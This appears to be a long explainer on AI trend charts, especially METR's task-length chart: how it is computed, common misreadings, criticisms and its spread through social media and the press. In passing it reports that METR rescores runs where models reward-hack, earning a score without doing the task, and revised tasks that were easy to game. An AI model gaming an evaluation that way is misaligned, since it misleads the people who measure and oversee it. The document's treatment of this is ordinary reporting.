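# How viral trend charts of AI progress shape public beliefs about AI timelines

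## What are AI trend charts, and what does a straight line on a logarithmic scale mean?

AI trend charts plot some measure of artificial intelligence against time. The measure may be the computing power used to build a model, the difficulty of the tasks it can do, its combined score on many tests, or the price of using it. Research groups draw these charts to track the field and estimate where it is heading. A few now circulate far outside the field, where people use them to argue about how soon AI will match human workers.

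The best-known AI trend chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. By February 2026, the website of Coast FM, a British radio station, was describing the whole tech world as "hanging on the latest update to one graph" (*AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, 2026). On social media, the graph usually appears as a screenshot with a line or two of comment. The horizontal axis shows calendar years, and the vertical axis shows lengths of time, from seconds to hours. A couple of dozen dots, some labelled with the names of familiar models, rise from the lower left to the upper right, with a straight line through them. Often somebody has extended the line past the last dot into future years.

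Each dot represents one model, placed at its release date. Its height shows the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that METR predicts the model will complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates the horizon from a curve fitted to the model's successes and failures on more than a hundred software tasks, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Some dots have a vertical bar showing the confidence interval, the range of values that are plausible given the data.

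The line through the dots is a trendline. Whoever draws it chooses a type of curve and a fitting window, the period whose dots are used in the fit. Beyond the last dot, the line is an extrapolation, which assumes the pattern will continue. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced the chart, extrapolated the trend two to four years ahead, to AI agents able to do a wide range of week-long tasks.

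### Linear and logarithmic scales

The chart would be nearly unreadable with an ordinary vertical axis. GPT-2 (2019) could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, while GPT-5 (2025) could complete tasks that take around three hours, a ratio of 5,400 according to the newsletter Understanding AI. If the point for three hours were ten centimeters above the bottom of the chart, the point for two seconds would be a fiftieth of a millimeter above it, and most of the early models would appear to sit on the bottom line.

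On an ordinary, linear scale, equal distances represent equal additions. A logarithmic (log) scale uses equal distances for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Each step is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months, plotted on a linear chart and a log chart, each 100 millimeters tall.

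| Year | Value | Height on a linear axis (0 to 1,024) | Height on a log axis (1 to 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 mm | 0 mm |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 mm | 20 mm |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6 mm | 40 mm |
| 3 | 64 | 6 mm | 60 mm |
| 4 | 256 | 25 mm | 80 mm |
| 5 | 1,024 | 100 mm | 100 mm |

On the linear axis, three quarters of the rise happens in the last year, so growth seems to take off around year 4. But the timing of that takeoff depends on where the chart ends. If the data stopped at year 3 and the axis were rescaled to 64, growth would seem to take off around year 2. On the log axis, the line rises by the same 20 millimeters every year, so no takeoff appears.

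A logarithmic axis never reaches zero, so whoever draws the chart must pick a bottom value. If the data run from 1 to 1,000, starting the axis at 0.001 instead of 1 squeezes them into the top half of the chart and makes the line half as steep. Readers therefore can't learn anything from how steep the line looks until they read the units.

### The formula behind the line

A quantity that grows exponentially follows the formula

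H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the value at the start, t is the time elapsed and D is the doubling time. When t equals D the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled. When t equals 2D it has quadrupled. Taking the logarithm to base 2 of both sides turns the multiplication into addition and brings the exponent down:

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/D

This equation describes a straight line that starts at log₂ H₀ and has a slope of 1/D, the number of doublings per unit of time. Because a log axis places each value at the height of its logarithm, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line on the same axes means a shorter doubling time.

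Most published charts mark powers of ten, which changes only a constant in the formula. One doubling is about 0.301 orders of magnitude, so the doubling time D is 0.301 divided by the slope in orders of magnitude per year. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the field, lists growth in the computing used to train leading language models as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing 0.301 by 0.7 gives 0.43 years, or 5.2 months, which matches the doubling time on the dashboard.

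Two points are enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time. GPT-2 and GPT-5 differ by a factor of 5,400, or about 12.4 doublings, and were released about 78 months apart, so the doubling time was a little over six months. METR's 2025 fit, which used all the models up to that March, gave about seven months.

Doubling times that sound similar can produce very different growth. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year and 35-fold in three years. One that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three.

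A line's starting height and slope can also be wrong independently. If every measurement is too high by the same factor, the whole line shifts upward but its slope doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, found something close to this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* after reworking METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error in those human times moved the models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The slope could still be biased if the human experts were stronger on the harder tasks, which the analyst lacked the data to test.

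A straight line on a log plot means a constant percentage growth rate. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is shrinking and growth is superexponential. If it bends downward, the percentage growth rate is falling, although the quantity may still grow by more each year than the year before. The early part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, also looks straight. People have long disputed whether to expect straight lines to stay straight, as with Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years), and answering that question requires evidence from outside the plot.

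Equal distances on the axis also don't have to mean equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. So moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on the chart.

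### The main families of chart

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, which publishes the standard data, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over the whole period, it has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000. The largest training run in that record is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Public trackers reuse the data. Poleg, for example, plots only the exponent, so each unit on the axis is a tenfold increase and Grok 4 would sit at about 26.7. A variant called effective compute adjusts the count upward to account for more efficient algorithms.

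Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a slightly slower growth rate of 4.4-fold a year, a doubling roughly every six months, for notable AI models of all kinds since 2010. Neither figure is a correction of the other, because they cover different groups of models over different periods.

The compute line rises because companies use more chips, better chips and longer training runs, but these trends may not all continue. Training time for frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and the trend would reach that limit around 2027 (interval: 2025 to 2029). Compute growth could then slow unless developers add chips faster.

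METR's task-length chart measures tasks by how long they take humans. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, after this update, the frontier stood at tasks of about one work week and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

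The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, into a single scale. It exists because individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, meaning that the best models approach the maximum score and their results no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI can infer which of two benchmarks is harder by comparing the results of models tested on both, and good results on harder benchmarks raise a model's score more. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

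The resulting points have no natural meaning. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it makes no sense to call a model with 174 points a third more capable than one with 130. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, up from 169. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared. Models without that feature had advanced at 6 points a year.

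Epoch AI plots the index on a linear axis, which can confuse readers. A straight line there means a constant number of points per year rather than repeated doubling. But the same progress can appear as steady growth in index points and exponential growth in METR's time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

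Cost charts show how the price of a fixed level of performance changes over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, uses price data from Epoch AI and the firm Artificial Analysis to track the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. The price fell between fivefold and tenfold a year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. On a log axis this is a straight line sloping down, and the same formula gives a halving time of between 3.6 and 5.2 months. Researchers draw such charts because many record scores came from models that also cost more to run, so a chart of scores alone can overstate how much capability a dollar buys.

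Training compute is an input to AI development. Time horizons and ECI scores measure abilities, at least on the tests behind them, and cost charts relate inputs to abilities by showing the price of a fixed level of ability. To predict what AI will be able to do from a compute chart, a reader also has to assume how much ability each extra unit of compute adds. Predicting from an ability chart doesn't require that assumption, but the reader has to assume that the tests resemble the work they have in mind.

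### Timeline beliefs and the people who hold them

A timeline belief is a person's expectation of when AI will reach a stated level, such as human-level ability in most work. It may be a single year, a probability by some date or a vague sense of "soon". Many people choose artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive work, as the level, but definitions vary enough that the years two people give may not show whether they disagree.

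None of the charts has AGI marked on its axis, so readers infer for themselves what the trend means for AGI, and they reach different conclusions. METR's chart, for example, measures performance on programming and AI research tasks. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Star, 2026) reports that techno-optimists have taken it as a sign that AGI is close, people worried about AI safety have taken it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and chief executives have changed strategy in case AI replaces whole departments.

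It helps to keep three audiences apart, because they meet the charts in different ways and leave different evidence behind.

The general public mostly sees trend charts secondhand, through news reports and reposts, and often in simplified form. Coast FM, for instance, told its audience that AI was getting twice as good every seven months, when METR had measured a doubling in the length of tasks AI could complete. Finding out what the public believes about timelines requires surveys.

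Policymakers see the charts in briefings and official reports. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer written with policymakers in mind, suggests that an overworked policymaker with time for only one indicator should arguably follow METR's. Policymakers' speeches and documents are public, so we can see when they cite a chart, but they may have held the same view long before seeing it.

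Forecasters and AI insiders read the underlying papers, argue over how the trend lines are fitted, and often publish predictions with specific dates. They sometimes derive these dates explicitly from a trend's slope. For example, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* starts from growth of about tenfold a year, predicts that this growth will slow, and still suggests a median of three years to AGI.

A chart has changed someone's timeline belief if the person saw it, afterwards held a different expectation about the same level of AI, and would not have made that change without the chart. The last condition is hard to establish because new dots appear when new models come out, so people see the chart in the same weeks that they try the model, read news about it and hear their colleagues' reactions. People who already expect AGI soon may also be more likely to look for and share such charts, which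 could produce a correlation between seeing charts and expecting AGI soon even if the charts changed no one's mind.

A chart is also distinct from the finding it displays. Someone who reads the sentence "task length doubles every seven months" might revise a forecast as much as someone who sees the graph. In that case, the measurement would have changed the forecast, and the graph would matter only for how many people it reached. Reports of changed minds seldom separate these effects. In November 2026, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a METR report had "updated many towards shorter timelines". That report covered at length how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, so the remark does not isolate the effect of any chart, nor does it give forecasts from before and after the report.

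An experiment could isolate the effect of the picture on participants by randomly assigning some to see the chart and others to read the same facts in words. Forecasts recorded before and after a chart's release can show that beliefs changed and roughly when, but not why. Forecasters can explain what changed their minds, though they may misjudge what persuaded them. Counts of shares and views show only that the chart was available to see.

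## How is the METR task-length chart made, and how is it misread?

METR makes the chart by giving people and AI models the same computer tasks. It ranks the tasks by how long people take to do them, then looks for the length at which each model starts to fail more often than it succeeds.

### From human working times to one dot

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check whether it was completed successfully. One task, described in a review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is to speed up a Python program by running it on a graphics processor, which takes a human specialist about eight hours. The set also includes very short tasks, because a model as weak as GPT-2 would otherwise succeed at almost nothing.

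To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking that the task worked.

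To test a model on these tasks, METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns their results. Staff adjust the setup on a small separate set of tasks, then run the model six independent times on every task in the main set, limiting the time and amount of text for each run. They check the results for reward hacks, in which the model earns the score without doing the task as intended, and rescore those runs. Measuring one model usually takes at least one to two weeks.

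METR then fits a curve to each model's results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Fitting the formula means choosing two numbers, h and k. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the fraction is one half. The second, k, sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t, an S-shape that falls from near 100% to near 0%.

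The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model makes 20 runs at each of five task lengths.

| Human time (invented) | Successful runs out of 20 | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 minutes | 19 | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 16 | 81% |
| 1 hour | 10 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 19% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 5% |

In the best fit, h is one hour and k is about 1.03. The model's dot on the 50% chart therefore goes at its release date on the horizontal axis and one hour on the vertical axis. The curve crosses 80% at about 16 minutes, so the dot on the 80% chart goes at that height.

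Suppose a newer model does exactly as well on the three shorter lengths but succeeds 8 times instead of 4 on the four-hour tasks, and 5 times instead of once on the 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon doubles to about two hours, but its 80% horizon falls from 16 minutes to 14, even though it did no worse at any length. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can fit the better results on long tasks only by becoming flatter everywhere.

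Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, acknowledged this effect in a January 2026 note for METR on the limits of the method. Kwa wrote that a more flexible curve would be better, but that METR had too few tasks to fit one well and wanted a method people could easily understand. In October, Fithian fitted such a curve, a spline, to METR's data, and it predicted held-out results better.

The gap between the two charts is large for real models too. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Someone who wants GPT-5 to succeed four times out of five therefore has to give it tasks about a fifth as long as those it completes half the time.

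METR calculates the vertical bar on each dot by drawing a random sample from its own tasks and runs, refitting the curve, and repeating this many times. The bar covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the set, but it doesn't account for errors that all the tasks share.

### How the chart has changed since March 2025

The first version of the chart, in March 2025, used about 170 tasks. METR found then that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown about 2.4-fold in the next nine months, but by Kwa's count it grew about sixfold.

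That growth made the best models harder to measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs a good number of tasks that the model usually fails, and few of the tasks were still that hard for the best models.

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the post announcing the change, reports 73 new tasks, 15 removed and 53 revised, often because the old versions were confusing or easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

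METR remeasured 14 models. Some of the dots moved a long way, although the models themselves were the same.

| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, January 2026 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
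| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

This is why some articles give GPT-5 a horizon of a little over two hours and others give more than three. The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the line steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR judged that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, which followed a slightly different trend. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused the original values for the oldest models instead of remeasuring them.

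The larger set soon ran short as well. In March, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which is about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. The dot alone could therefore hardly show whether the model was on the long-run trend, behind it or far ahead.

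On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anyone who kept plotting the newest models after that was using measurements in the range METR had called unreliable.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, whose title describes the capabilities of AI models as "getting harder to measure", extended the range again. The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Models did much worse on some new open-ended tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was among the models at the new work-week frontier, but most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal reported.

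The change from 131 days to the update's 3.6 months (about 110 days) can't be attributed to faster progress alone. The January revision had cut the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth just by changing the tasks, with mostly the same models. The estimate also depends on the chosen period, and a later section covers how that choice affects forecasts.

Newsroom America and Faisal both reported that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but METR's headline figure in March 2025 was seven months. Four months is close to the trend since 2023 on the January 2026 tasks. A reader who compared the misreported four months with the current 3.6 would conclude that the pace had hardly changed in a year and a half, when METR's headline doubling time had almost halved.

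### What people take the horizon to mean

Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told Grace Huckins of MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. The journalist Derek Thompson, who quotes the remark, listed several major misunderstandings after talking with METR employees. METR's question-and-answer page and Kwa's note correct many of these.

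The hours on the chart's axis are the time a task takes a human, used as a measure of difficulty. The most common misreading is that they show how long an AI can work unaided. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A model might finish an eight-hour task in a few hours. If it ran all night on a two-hour task and failed, METR would still count that as a failure on a two-hour task.

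A model also cannot reach a long time horizon by doing many short tasks. Solving a thousand separate one-hour math problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work. METR is interested in work whose steps depend on each other, such as fixing a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault. The longer units on the chart also refer to working time. Kwa counts a month as 167 hours, so a "week" means about 40 hours of work, not seven full days.

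People also apply the number to all intellectual work. When METR used the same method in other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Kwa wrote that horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models process images poorly. A model with a two-hour horizon on software would therefore have a horizon of one to three minutes on this kind of computer use. Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

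According to METR, an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day's work and so replace a worker. One reason is that the task times come from people METR hired, who started each task without prior context, like a new employee or a freelancer on the first day. Somebody who already knows the project might do the same task much faster, so eight hours on the chart may equal much less than a day of that person's work. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks in the original study, and in follow-up work their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

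Readers can also misread the 50% threshold as meaning that a model has an even chance of success on every task near its horizon. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's original horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

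If each run were a coin toss, only one task in 64 would end in six failures out of six. But GPT-5 fails many tasks every time because of something about the task, so asking it to try again doesn't help. A person who learns which tasks those are can avoid assigning them and get a success rate well above 50% on the rest.

How useful a 50% success rate is depends on whether someone checks the work. The discussion around Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* contrasted two users of a system that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks. A researcher who reviews every result gains a great deal by keeping the good ones and discarding the rest. A company that sends the output straight to customers needs a success rate between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the business.

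That second user can't get a horizon from METR's chart. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than METR had in total. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

Some readers, like Coast FM, mistake a ratio of horizons for a ratio of ability or usefulness. GPT-5's horizon is 5,400 times as long as GPT-2's, but "5,400 times as capable" has no clear meaning. Kwa wrote that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation either. A model that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix. To measure how much time a model saves, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the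 output and doing the remaining work by hand.

Finally, people read the dots too precisely. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa admitted to having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between two models are somewhat safer, because models tend to find the same tasks hard and an unlucky choice of tasks shifts both dots in the same direction. Kwa still thought it made little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

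The chart also leaves out some models. METR measures the models it has time for, and as of the summer of 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measured time horizon. A stretch with no new record on the chart may only mean that METR hasn't finished measuring.

### Objections to the measure itself

Even when people read the chart correctly, the time humans take on these tasks may not be a good measure of AI ability. Critics have disputed the choice of tasks, the figures for how long humans take, and the link between a task's length and its difficulty.

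In their essay *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis granted that METR's paper made no claim about tasks in general, and blamed social media posts for generalizing its result. But they also doubted that software tasks could represent other kinds of tasks. They argued that AI developers have probably produced a lot of extra training data aimed at software tests, because a program can check whether code works, and that progress might look quite different in fields without such checks.

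METR concedes much of this. Kwa noted that developers can train models on any task that a program can grade. To write gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities at all, METR would have to make them more realistic than the laboratories' own training tasks, which is hard. METR found similar trends in other fields, which partly answers the criticism. But in mathematics, where the horizons are closest to those in software, a program can also check the answers.

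Another criticism draws on METR's own data. In the original study, the researchers scored their tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work that most of the tasks lacked. *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. The essay argues that the graph of these results should have been the headline, since METR accepted that the messier tasks were more like real work, and that it would have attracted far less attention.

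The complaint is fair about the level of ability. In 2025, the messy half of the tasks was a better guide to what the models could do in an ordinary software job. The complaint is weaker against the trend, because a low success rate in one year doesn't show how fast the rate is rising. Kwa regards the slope as one of the study's most important results, much more important than any model's exact horizon.

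The human times are another weak point. Some tasks have no timed attempts, and Kwa acknowledged that the rest have few. One unusually slow or fast worker can therefore change a task's measured length a good deal.

METR replies that such errors mostly cancel out. When its researchers added random noise to the human times, the results hardly changed. Kwa argued that even an error that grows with task length would matter little, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. That range is 13.3 doublings. As a rough illustration, suppose METR's times are right for the shortest tasks but drift steadily upward until they are double the true times for the longest. The true range would then be 12.3 doublings, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer than METR's figure.

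That reply works for the long-run trend but much less well for recent changes of pace. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. If the same twofold error fell entirely within the last three doublings, the models would really have made only two, and the true doubling time for that period would be 50% longer than the measured one. The problem has become more important since, because the November 2026 figures depend on even longer tasks, most of them with estimated times.

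METR's treatment of failed human attempts also affects the heights of the dots. If a person gives up after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours, but METR ignores the attempt because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Other choices make the horizons longer. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR hired, so using their times as the standard would shorten every model's horizon.

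The most fundamental objection is that longer tasks aren't necessarily harder. Copying out a thousand addresses takes hours but little skill, and a short proof may need an idea that most people would never have. METR tries to exclude tasks like copying addresses by leaving out work that people could split into independent pieces, but even among the remaining tasks, a longer one isn't always harder.

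The evidence that longer tasks are harder for models is mixed. Across the whole chart, from seconds to hours, models clearly do worse as tasks get longer, but within a narrower range, length predicts success much less well. GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks of about two hours and always failed on others, so something besides length decided the outcome. The flat stretch that Fithian found between two and 30 minutes supports the same conclusion, and Fithian recommends publishing horizons together with diagnostic plots that show how well length tracks difficulty. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, its test built from paid freelance programming jobs, even though price should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes. Kwa reported this result and wrote that he still didn't know the reason.

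Kwa defends the horizon by arguing that it turns a test score into something people can picture, and that imprecise estimates are enough to show the rate of improvement when horizons range over several orders of magnitude. This supports using the chart to follow progress on software and research tasks over several years, but gives much less support to claims about one new model or about kinds of work that METR didn't test.

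The meaning of task length becomes unclear at the top of the axis. METR's original tasks were all self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do one entirely alone. Kwa wrote that there was no right answer, because METR had no tasks in which the AI had to interact with a person.

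## How did the charts spread on social media and in the press?

In the winter of 2022–23, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a picture comparing the sizes of two OpenAI models spread on social media. A small dot represented GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a giant circle represented GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, with 100 trillion. The GPT-4 figure was false. It seems to come from Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, who told Wired in August 2021 that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. When an interviewer raised the picture in January 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "complete bullshit". OpenAI left the size out of its technical report on GPT-4 that March, and the best-known unofficial estimate is about 1.8 trillion parameters, less than a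 fiftieth of the number in the picture.

The circles showed two numbers, neither of which measured ability. Readers who concluded that GPT-4 would be hundreds of times better than GPT-3 made that inference themselves. METR's chart, which became far better known, is based on real measurements and a published method, so checking whether its numbers are genuine catches few of the errors people introduce when they share it.

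### The route of METR's chart

METR published its study on March 19, 2025, and announced it in a thread on X. Marcus and Davis wrote that spring that the thread "took off". On April 16, OpenAI released two new models, o3 and o4-mini. METR tested them, added them to the graph and found faster improvement than it had reported in March, which started a second wave of posts. By then the Financial Times had also covered the graph. Marcus and Davis found people using it to predict, for example, that within 12 months AI would do "a reasonable job on most >1hr messiest cognitive tasks". METR had tested software tasks, and the models had done badly on the messier half.

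Most charts make news once, but METR adds a dot to its chart whenever it measures a new model, which gives people a reason to post the whole chart again. AI companies also have an interest in the results. Kevin Roose wrote in a New York Times article, which The Star republished in April 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores".

The scenario AI 2027 brought METR's chart to another audience, alongside a much steeper forecast. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario on April 3, 2025, two weeks after METR's study. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, and it uses METR's data to support that date. METR had extended a straight line with a doubling time of seven months. AI 2027 started from the faster pace of the most recent models and assumed that the pace would keep increasing,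 so its curve bends upward even on a log scale. On that curve, by 2027 AI can do software tasks that take people years.

A member of the AI 2027 team said they had formed their views and mostly finished writing the scenario before METR's graph came out. Readers could easily but mistakenly assume that the graph led to the scenario, since it appears there as evidence. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) pointed out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that other famous charts of a coming AI takeoff often rest on the same concept and data as METR's. Someone who has seen METR's plot, the AI 2027 curve and a later forecast built on either may think three sources agree, when all three depend on one set of tasks.

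Benjamin Todd presented METR's chart as the most important graph in AI in an explainer written just after METR released the analysis. The phrase "the most important chart in the world" was already in use when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is often credited with it, published *The Most Important Charts In The World*. That post, a light-hearted collection of answers to a question asked on Twitter, introduced METR's graph as one "which is often given that label". In November 2026, ErnestScribbler linked to the post as a place where the chart "has been called" the most important in the world, and added, "You've all seen it."

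Essays brought the trend to people who don't follow AI research. In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, which compared people who dismissed AI progress with those who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020. Schrittwieser showed METR's chart, then added results from an OpenAI test covering 44 occupations so that the argument did not rest on software alone. The essay forecast that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. This wording treats METR's measure of task difficulty as the length of time a model can work.

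Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, reached a much larger audience in February 2026 with *Something Big Is Happening*, which drew tens of millions of views on X. It too began with the weeks before the pandemic. Shumer described METR's result in prose, saying that AI could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, and that this length was doubling about every seven months, perhaps faster recently. Readers didn't need a chart to understand the passage, so any effect it had on them came from the finding itself.

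Later that month METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and the chart reached general news. Coast FM said the new result "turned the dial from feverish to panicked". The newsletter and video channel Natural 20 presented the graph as the scariest chart in AI. Its writer argued that critics of the numbers were missing the point, because the slope would be the same even if the true horizon were half as long.

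That holds if every model's horizon is too long by the same factor. Nathan Witkin disputed that assumption in *Against the METR graph*, first posted on Substack in January and later published in edited form by Transformer. He argued that METR's human testers included too few specialists, who might be only a little faster than other testers on short tasks but much faster on long ones. The true curve would then be shallower.

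Witkin's essay was widely shared, and several explainers followed. Thompson described the main misunderstandings of the chart on March 17, and on April 2 Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that "the most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon". Only paying subscribers could read either article in full. A screenshot of the chart was free to see and repost, so it could spread more easily than these two careful accounts.

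Roose's article and an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast brought the chart to a business audience in the same month. Roose described it as an obsession among AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers, and repeated a half-serious remark that the chart was holding up the global stock market. Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani told him that METR's measurements had "escaped containment from the Silicon Valley AI community". In the Odd Lots episode, *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), hosts Joe Weisenthal and Tracy Alloway interviewed METR's president, Chris Painter, and staff member Joel Becker. One host said that many investment decisions were being based on the charts and that hardly anyone mentioned METR's safety mission.

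Painter replied that METR's motive was different from the reason the world was interested. METR wanted to know when the common reassurance that AI can't do enough on its own to be dangerous would stop being true. The measure it built for that purpose also happened to be easy for investors to understand.

The update of November 20, 2026, shows how quickly different versions of a result appear. Kinniment and colleagues put two findings in their title, that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and that they were getting harder to measure. Faisal's article on the update, headlined *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, mentions only the improvement in its headline. Newsroom America's headline included a different qualification, that models lag on judgment, but its article summarized two shorter summaries of a report in MIT Technology Review. METR's first doubling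 time changed from seven months to four, either in that report or in one of the summaries.

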